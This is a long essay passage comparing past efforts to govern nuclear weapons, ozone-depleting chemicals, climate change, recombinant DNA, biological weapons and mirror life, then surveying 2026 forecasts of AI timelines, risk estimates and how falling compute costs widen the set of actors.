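In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis some messages between Moscow and Washington took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

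The Cuban Missile Crisis was probably one of several causes of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Negotiations had started in 1958, and radioactive fallout had already turned many people against testing. The talks had stalled largely over underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. This allowed the superpowers to keep testing underground, and they carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. But the treaty greatly reduced fallout, and it survived the rest of the Cold War.

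The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The five countries that had tested one before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections of their civilian plants and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy had worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries did not want a bomb or relied on an ally's. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. Still, with fewer nuclear powers, later agreements needed the consent of fewer governments, so the treaty probably helped to preserve other opportunities for agreement.

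The superpowers began limiting their own arsenals in 1972 with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I). A study of the Baruch Plan's failure, issued by the U.S. Congress that year, said there was hope "as never before" of ending the arms race. The world's nuclear stockpile then grew by more than half before it began to fall.

| Year | Event | US warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
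|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | 9 | 0 |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 170 | 1 |
| 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 29,500 | 9,500 |
| 1986 | World peak | 23,000 | 40,000 |
| 2026 | New START expires | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The American numbers up to 1986 come from declassified records, while the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The last row uses the rough expert estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has a little over 12,000 now.

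The large cuts came when the Cold War ended. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 reduced long-range weapons. That autumn both governments also announced matching withdrawals of thousands of short-range weapons, without negotiating a treaty.

Fear explains the agreements of 1963 better than it explains these cuts. There were scares in the early 1980s too, but the decisive change was political, because Gorbachev wanted to end a rivalry that his country could not afford. Few people in 1980 could have predicted this. A government that postponed action in the hope of such a change would have been relying on an event that nobody knew how to bring about, without knowing how long to wait.

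### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty in the series that began with SALT I. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Fox News puts the number deployed at about 1,700 each, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, but both governments said they were still observing the limits.

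New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept. He called the treaty a bad deal and wanted a new one that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. China refused, and Russia said any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

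No binding limit has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he found an informal extension hard to imagine. The United States and Russia restored a high-level link between their armed forces that they had suspended in 2021, and both said talks should start soon. Talks had not started by late September, when Peskov said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The United States and China have agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this agreement does not limit how many either country builds.

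This is good evidence for the coordination premise, at least for nuclear arms. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on limits by themselves. Now the United States insists on including China, and Russia insists on including Britain and France. China has little reason to accept a ceiling while it has less than a sixth as many warheads as either rival, and if it waits until it has caught up, the ceiling will be higher. The obstacles are still political, though. Russia and the United States could restore the old limits within weeks if both wanted to, since neither has had time to build far beyond them.

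### Judging the delay in hindsight

The chance of still being able to act later depends on the measure. After a few years of mass production, there was almost no chance of a world without national nuclear arsenals. The chance of limiting tests was much higher. The chance of deep cuts also turned out to be high, but they came forty years after Baruch's speech, and the world still has more than a thousand times as many warheads as in 1946. One technology's history isn't enough to estimate a general probability, but it is a reason to ask whether a measure depends on the danger still being small, as international ownership did, or can be adopted later, as a hotline could.

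The absence of nuclear war since the failure of 1946, which people who favour waiting can cite, is weak evidence that waiting was safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the peak of the arsenals in 1986, the total risk over those 37 years would have been about 31 percent. Almost nobody would knowingly accept that risk, yet peace would still have been the more likely outcome.

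Survivorship bias is a further problem. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, any historian looking back will find that none happened, whether the risk was large or small, so survival is no evidence of the size of the risk. But it is far from certain that a nuclear war would have ended humanity, as Ord says of the Cuban crisis. If most such wars would have left survivors, the absence of one is some evidence that the risk was lower.

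For example, suppose the chance of nuclear war over the whole period was either 50 percent or 5 percent, and that one war in ten would have left nobody to record it. Among the histories that someone survives to record, 53 percent would be free of nuclear war in the first case and 95 percent in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now give the second a probability of about 64 percent, which is a real but small reason for reassurance.

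Close calls are more informative, because people survive to examine them whether the underlying risk is high or low. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Historians disagree about how close each incident came to causing war. Both happened while the superpowers still lacked the agreement they had failed to reach in 1946.

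## Ozone, climate and dangerous biology

Nuclear weapons are an unusually hard case, because every government that built a large arsenal wanted to keep it. Efforts to control other dangers have gone differently. Governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer before scientists had settled how much damage those chemicals were doing. They agreed on climate change much later, and their commitments were looser. Biologists have twice tried to hold back their own research, the second time to prevent the creation of an organism that does not yet exist.

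### A treaty before proof

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then gives up that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

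The chemistry was sound, but estimates of the damage kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 percent. A government waiting for better science would have had good reason to relax. Then, in May 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring, which no model had predicted.

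The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had already convened talks, which produced a convention in March 1985 that promised research but set no limits. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists still disagreed about what was causing the Antarctic hole. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* reports that data confirming the link between these chemicals and ozone loss came out only after governments had signed. DeSombre, who has studied the treaty's history, points out that negotiators also began without knowing how much a solution would cost.

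Several things made agreement easier. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had a quarter of the market in the late 1970s. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified a substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, but it was not yet on sale in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research in the early 1980s, when regulation began to look unlikely, so the prospect of a treaty helped make substitutes available. Once limits were coming, companies that could make the newer, more expensive chemicals stood to profit.

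The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone, the country would still have gained more than $1.3 trillion. On these figures, it did not face the usual collective action problem, because it did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did.

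Other countries needed more persuasion. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which kept companies from moving their factories there, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains. As more countries joined, the market outside the treaty shrank and staying out became less attractive. China and India still held back until 1990, when richer countries agreed in London to create a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes. Poorer countries also had extra time to comply.

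### How the ozone treaty grew stricter

The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer, because halving the use of CFCs would still have let chlorine build up. But it provided for regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a large majority vote that bound everyone, without a new round of ratification. In London the members changed the goal from halving CFCs to eliminating them by 2000, and two years later they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. The OECD counts this procedure for tightening limits over time among the treaty's main innovations, along with the fund, the scientific reviews and the system for dealing with countries that fall behind.

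The Montreal Protocol's members also addressed a problem with the chemicals that replaced CFCs. One replacement, HFC-134a, does not harm ozone, but it traps more than a thousand times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members agreed to phase down HFCs as well. This is close to what Collingridge recommended for new technologies, which was to make decisions whose errors people can find and fix.

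The Montreal Protocol began with only 46 countries, though they included all the major producers of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Every country had joined by 2009. By 2011 the members had cut their use of these substances by about 98 percent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012), and most had met most of their targets well ahead of schedule. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

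Countries report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but anyone with the right instruments can measure those chemicals in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years even though countries reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

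### What waiting has cost the climate

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, most likely by about 3°C. The foreword to its report warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C and the best estimate at 3°C. In models of option value, people who wait are assumed to learn something useful. On this central question, 42 years of research narrowed the range but did not change the best estimate.

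Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrial countries. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country promised to help keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each chose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it.

UNEP, which measures the gap between such pledges and the cuts needed, calculated that global emissions would have to fall by 7.6 percent every year from 2020 to 2030 to get on track for 1.5°C, or by 2.7 percent a year for 2°C (UNEP, 2019). *Slash emissions now or face climate disaster, UN warns* reports that if serious action had begun in 2010, the rates would have been 3.3 percent for 1.5°C and 0.7 percent for 2°C (Galey and Hood, 2019). Ten years of delay therefore more than doubled the yearly cut needed for 1.5°C and almost quadrupled it for 2°C. Emissions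 that fall by 3.3 percent a year halve in about 21 years, but at 7.6 percent they halve in less than nine, before many power stations and factories have reached the end of their normal lives.

These rates can fairly be compared because they come from a single analysis. Later rates are harder to interpret. UNEP (2024) gave 7.5 percent a year for 1.5°C, about the same as the 2019 rate, but the cuts now had to continue until 2035 instead of 2030. In October 2026 UNEP concluded that the world could no longer meet the 1.5°C goal without overshooting it by more than 0.1°C. The summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) gives a new rate of 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2035.

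That is lower partly because the goal is easier. On the new path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The path also requires removing 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) compares this to about eight years of global emissions, and UNEP doubts that removal on that scale is achievable. The scenarios have also changed. UNEP's 2024 path for 2°C required emissions cuts of 4 percent a year, while the equivalent 2026 path requires a 24 percent cut by 2035, or about 2.7 percent a year.

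UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, told the Guardian, "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed," according to *UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming* (2026). People had said this many times before. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) links to its 2016 coverage of a warning that only three years remained to save the 1.5°C target, yet UNEP still considered the target attainable in 2019. The early warnings were right about the direction, but analysts could keep the target formally alive by assuming ever steeper cuts. The best outcome still available also gets worse gradually rather than on a single closing date, since five more years of emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

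The percentages also exaggerate how much the economic cost has grown, because solar panels were far more expensive in 2010. Since 2015, solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's scenarios projected. Prices fell largely because governments subsidized solar power and manufacturers improved with practice, which would not have happened if everyone had waited for cheaper panels.

Governments' limited action has had some effect. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 10 year summary* (2019) called the previous ten years a "lost decade" in some ways, but also described huge advances in technology and political support. In 2019 UNEP expected 3.2°C of warming if countries kept their pledges, and it now expects 2.6°C, though part of the difference may come from changes in method. Global emissions grew 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown 0.8 percent a year since. They were about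 the same in 2025 as in 2024, at 58.4 billion tonnes.

### Why the ozone model did not transfer

The Kyoto Protocol's designers borrowed from the Montreal Protocol by setting binding targets and asking rich countries to move first. But in July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound rich countries without also binding poorer ones, and the United States never ratified Kyoto.

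Robert Reinstein negotiated for the United States on both ozone and climate. ADST, an American archive of diplomatic oral history, credits the ozone agreement in its introduction to his recollections to fair burden-sharing, a compromise between American and European positions, and the presence of industry representatives. It describes the climate talks as limited to governments, with less support from the United States and China. Industry's interests probably mattered more than its presence. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell the same customers a replacement. Oil companies had no comparable product to sell in 1997, and coal companies still have none.

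Replacing fossil fuels is a far larger task than replacing CFCs. CFCs were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, while fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Richer countries have paid roughly $5 billion into the ozone fund since 1991. In 2024 they promised to mobilize $300 billion a year by 2035 for climate action in poorer countries, many of which called the amount far too small.

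Trade measures are also harder to use on climate. A country can refuse to buy refrigerators made with CFCs without disrupting much other trade, but almost everything countries trade involves fossil fuels at some stage. The European Union has begun to charge for the carbon emitted in making a few imports, such as steel and cement, and some of its trading partners regard even this as protectionism. No large country has the incentive that the United States had on ozone, because a country that cuts its own emissions pays for the cuts and receives only a fraction of the benefit.

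National policies can still work. In more than 220 evaluations that UNEP reviewed, carbon taxes and emissions trading were associated with emissions 5 to 13 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, but 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. So the remedy premise holds at least partly for climate change, but coordination has mostly failed.

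### Biologists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria, which might then spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

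In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace most of the moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the moratorium stayed in place for a few. In June 1976, less than two years after Berg's letter, the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded.

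Most biologists later concluded that the hazards had been much smaller than they had feared. The laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and tests showed that tumour-virus DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than in the virus itself. By the early 1980s the institutes had relaxed most of the rules. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it.

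The precautions were a real but modest burden on research. In 1978, for instance, a Harvard team had to travel to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to find a laboratory secure enough for its attempt to clone the human insulin gene. But the full moratorium lasted only seven months, and human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982. Researchers got some of the reassuring evidence from experiments they ran under the precautions. Asilomar is therefore a good example of an early restriction that imposed little burden and that people loosened as they learned, even if the original fear was mistaken.

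It was also an easy case in some ways. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and their leaders knew one another. The participants left biological weapons off the agenda.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

Governments had dealt with biological weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Britain had proposed such a ban in 1968, and in 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Negotiators finished quickly because they left out inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

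The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people at its height and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Soviet biologists had persuaded their leaders that new genetic techniques would produce better weapons, so Soviet weapons researchers were entering the field while American scientists were pausing their work in it for safety.

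In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Defectors described the Soviet biological weapons programme after 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

Someone who fears hasty agreements could point out that governments accepted the easy part of a treaty in 1972, the Biological Weapons Convention, and have never added the difficult part, inspections. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. But waiting might not have produced a better treaty, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment and,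 unlike CFC-11 production, a hidden fermenter leaves nothing in the air for distant instruments to detect. The convention has probably still done some good, since no government now openly claims a right to these weapons, but governments cannot use it to confirm that a country which denies having them is telling the truth.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed ones. Chemists can make mirror images of some of these molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly work by fitting the shapes of natural molecules, so they might not work against a mirror bacterium, and it could spread through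 people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

No one has made mirror bacteria. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that most experts think they are one to three decades away. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about the danger and called for safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several scientists who had hoped to create mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should, and the bacteria seem to offer few benefits. Because there is little to gain, restraint is much easier than it was with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners an obvious advantage.

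Other scientists have questioned the analysis. Dr Perrin, an immunologist, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that it needed a deeper discussion of how immune systems might respond and which drugs might still work. Nobody has been able to study a mirror organism, so *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), a Milo Way blog post comparing mirror life with Asilomar, goes too far in calling the risks well characterized. Researchers can test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, which is safer than making a mirror cell.

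The essay *Mirror Life* argues that a ban is premature because earlier calls to halt biotechnology predicted disasters that never came, while the benefits did. The record justifies some scepticism. But the recombinant DNA technique that worried scientists in 1974 promised enormous benefits, and mirror bacteria apparently do not. If their benefits were worth one ten-thousandth of the harm from an uncontrolled release, making them would be a mistake at any risk of such a release above one in 10,000. A moratorium is also easy to lift, whereas it may be impossible to eradicate a bacterium that has spread.

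The essay makes a stronger case when it defends research on mirror molecules, which is already useful. The practical difficulty is therefore deciding where that research should stop. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that several of its basic parts had already been built. Slides from the US National Academies (2025) list possible controls, including a ban on making complete mirror genomes and a system to monitor purchases of short strands of mirror DNA or RNA. Suppliers of these materials might serve as a checkpoint, much as the few makers of CFCs did.

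Mirror life has been discussed far more than it has been regulated. Participants at a February 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement against creating it unless research shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Ahead of a conference in Manchester, Gizmodo described a split between those who would abandon the goal of creating mirror life and those who would permit research within limits. Vogel's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes an October 2025 workshop in Washington that considered how to govern the work instead of whether it should ever happen.

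Public funders have done less. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's research funding body has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told the magazine he was disappointed that major funders had not imposed an immediate moratorium. Berg and his colleagues got a pause almost immediately because the experiments were about to happen and the people who would do them were listening. Mirror life is still a long way off, which gives governments time to prepare but also makes it easy to postpone a rule.

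### Comparing the cases

| Case | Warning to rule | Main actors | Substitutes | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 13 years (1974–1987) | A few producers; 46 countries at first | Known, but not yet on sale | National reports and air measurements |
| Climate | 18 years to Kyoto, 36 to Paris (1979–2015) | Nearly every country and industry | Expensive at first, now much cheaper | Emissions reports, but no penalty for missing targets |
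| Recombinant DNA | Under 2 years (1974–1976) | A small research community | Safer laboratories and weakened bacteria | Oversight by funders and universities |
| Biological weapons | 4 years from Britain's proposal (1968–1972) | All states, especially the superpowers | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | None |
| Mirror life | No binding international rule yet (warning in 2024) | A small research community | Mirror molecules without a living cell | Proposed monitoring of supplies |

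Speed is a poor measure of success, since governments agreed on biological weapons faster than on CFCs and got a much weaker result. Scientific certainty did not decide the outcome either. Governments restricted CFCs before the evidence was complete, but they have let greenhouse gas emissions grow for decades after the evidence on climate change became overwhelming. How much people stood to lose by changing seems to matter more. CFC producers could sell something else, and biologists could continue nearly all their experiments in safer laboratories, but fossil fuel producers stood to lose their main business.

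The five cases do not show which condition was essential, because favourable conditions tended to occur together. Ozone-depleting chemicals had few producers and could be substituted, and the treaty had trade measures and a way to detect cheating, so its success does not show whether a treaty could work without one of these. Mirror life may be more informative, since restraint seems to require little sacrifice but verification is weak. Hindsight also biases the choice of cases, because people remember warnings that led to a famous treaty or a lasting failure and tend to forget those that were ignored without consequence.

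Successful prevention leaves little evidence that it was necessary. NASA scientists simulated a world without limits on CFCs and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. People believe the simulation partly because they saw the damage begin with the Antarctic hole. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, the hole might never have grown large enough to notice, and sceptics might now cite Molina and Rowland's warning as a false alarm.

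## Forecasts of how much time is left for AI agreements

The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning. Whether governments have that long to agree on AI depends on how fast the technology improves and how fast it spreads. In 2026, forecasters' median dates for highly capable AI ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. Much of the disagreement arose because they were answering different questions.

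### Three sets of dates

The latest dates come from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed them in April and May, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. AGI loosely means AI that matches humans at most mental work, but the institute's definition is demanding. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

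The 2050 date also assumes that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent. If it happens, they see a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying the medians, a rough method, gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

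These are forecasts of what a panel will believe in the future, so they are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report on the same panel, contained an error about a question framed this way, and the institute revised the report after readers objected.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives much earlier dates for a narrower milestone, the automated coder. An AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They relied heavily on data from METR, a research organization that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks would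 take a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thinks this length doubles every four months, and Lifland every four and a half.

In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI. Forecasters gave general AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by March 2028 and a 75 percent chance by October 2036. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test using text, images and audio, with judges trying to expose it, and can direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Unlike the Metaculus criteria, the institute's definition of AGI requires no physical skill but does require the AI to outdo accomplished professionals in every office job.

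### Why the dates differ

The forecasts also assume different things about politics. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. That assumption is sensible for estimating how long governments have if they do nothing, but it gives earlier dates than a forecast that took everything into account. The institute's panelists were not told to assume this, so they could allow for regulation, war or a chip shortage.

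People who expect the same results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, over the next few years can still disagree about what those results mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil trusts benchmarks less than Lifland does as a guide to whether AI can do people's jobs, but he doesn't necessarily expect slower progress on them. Evidence from workplaces might settle that dispute, but more benchmark results will not.

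Uncertainty about how useful AI is to programmers now can also move the forecast date by nearly two years. The AI Futures Project's preferred method starts from how much faster programmers work with AI. If they work *u* times as fast, the simple version of the model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses are that *u* is 2 today, that the doubling time is five months, and that *u* will be 20 when the automated coder arrives. So *u* − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. But he treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value of *u* today, because a METR study found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2. Starting from 1.04, reaching 20 takes almost nine doublings, or about 44 months.

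The group also extrapolated from the length of tasks and from AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. They also leave room for much later dates. The group's model gave a nearly 90 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2035, but a third member, Brendan Halstead, thought this overconfident and lowered his own figure to 80 percent.

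### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have done quite well over a single year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Their median forecast for the top AI score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 percent, and the best model got 40.7. They underestimated progress in cybersecurity, expecting 62 percent on one test when the result was 82. They also expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure.

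Most of these people believed that AI would soon outperform humans at everything. Those who expected this by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 no more accurately than those who expected it later. Accurate predictions about one year therefore do little to help us choose between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2050.

The institute's panel underestimated the speed of AI progress on at least one measure. When the survey opened, the best model could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent reliability, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. If task length doubled every four months, it would rise from three hours to eight in less than six months.

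Older checks of AI forecasts had mixed results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from Katja Grace's survey of AI experts six years earlier and judged the experts' expectations about right overall, though deciding when AI has met a milestone is partly subjective. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak evidence that Metaculus users had expected more progress than occurred. Forecasters do not seem to err consistently in one direction, so there is no simple way to correct their forecasts.

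The long-range dates have been very unstable. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the Metaculus median for general AI was once 50 years away and had fallen to 2033 by February 2026. By October 2026 it was 2030. The date for weakly general AI has moved both ways. In August 2025 it was April 2027, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In June 2026 Metaculus forecasts put it at June 2028, and in October at September 2027. Kokotajlo's view moved much further. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* infers that his median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he thought there was an even chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030.

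Such changes may be reasonable responses to surprising evidence. But a government that had planned around the median forecast from 2018 would have had to discard its plans within a few years, and today's median forecasts could move as far in either direction.

### Estimates of the danger

Estimates of the risk itself have weaker support than estimates of dates. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten. Both figures are his personal judgment. His estimate for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, about one in 10,000 per century, is better founded. The fossil record shows how long species survive such dangers, but there is no comparable evidence for a technology that nobody has built yet.

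Other estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Metaculus users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1 percent. Three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's review gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The questions differ, since a catastrophe could take longer than five years or leave survivors. The respondents differ too, since the second survey recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, which probably attracted people who were already worried.

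Nobody can check such estimates the way people check weather forecasts, because AGI will arrive only once. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. AGI forecasters also have no reason to fear a bad score for failing to predict human extinction. Averaging many guesses cancels some individual errors, but not a mistake that most forecasters share.

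Even a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, so the disagreement matters mainly for deciding how much to sacrifice for safety.

Some of the harms forecast from AI could also make agreement harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts put the chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 at about 25 percent if AI progresses rapidly.

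### How more parties come to matter

Few companies can train the most capable models today, so an agreement that covered those companies' home countries would cover most of the danger. But more companies will be able to reach any given level of ability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If algorithms need three times less computing each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, a 27th as many. If five companies can afford to train that model today, and the number doubles each time the computing requirement halves, 135 companies could afford it in three years, many of them probably in countries outside the first agreement.

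The true rate is very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval from five to fourteen months. After three years, the model in the example would still take 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the slow end, but 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> at the fast end, about 25 times fewer.

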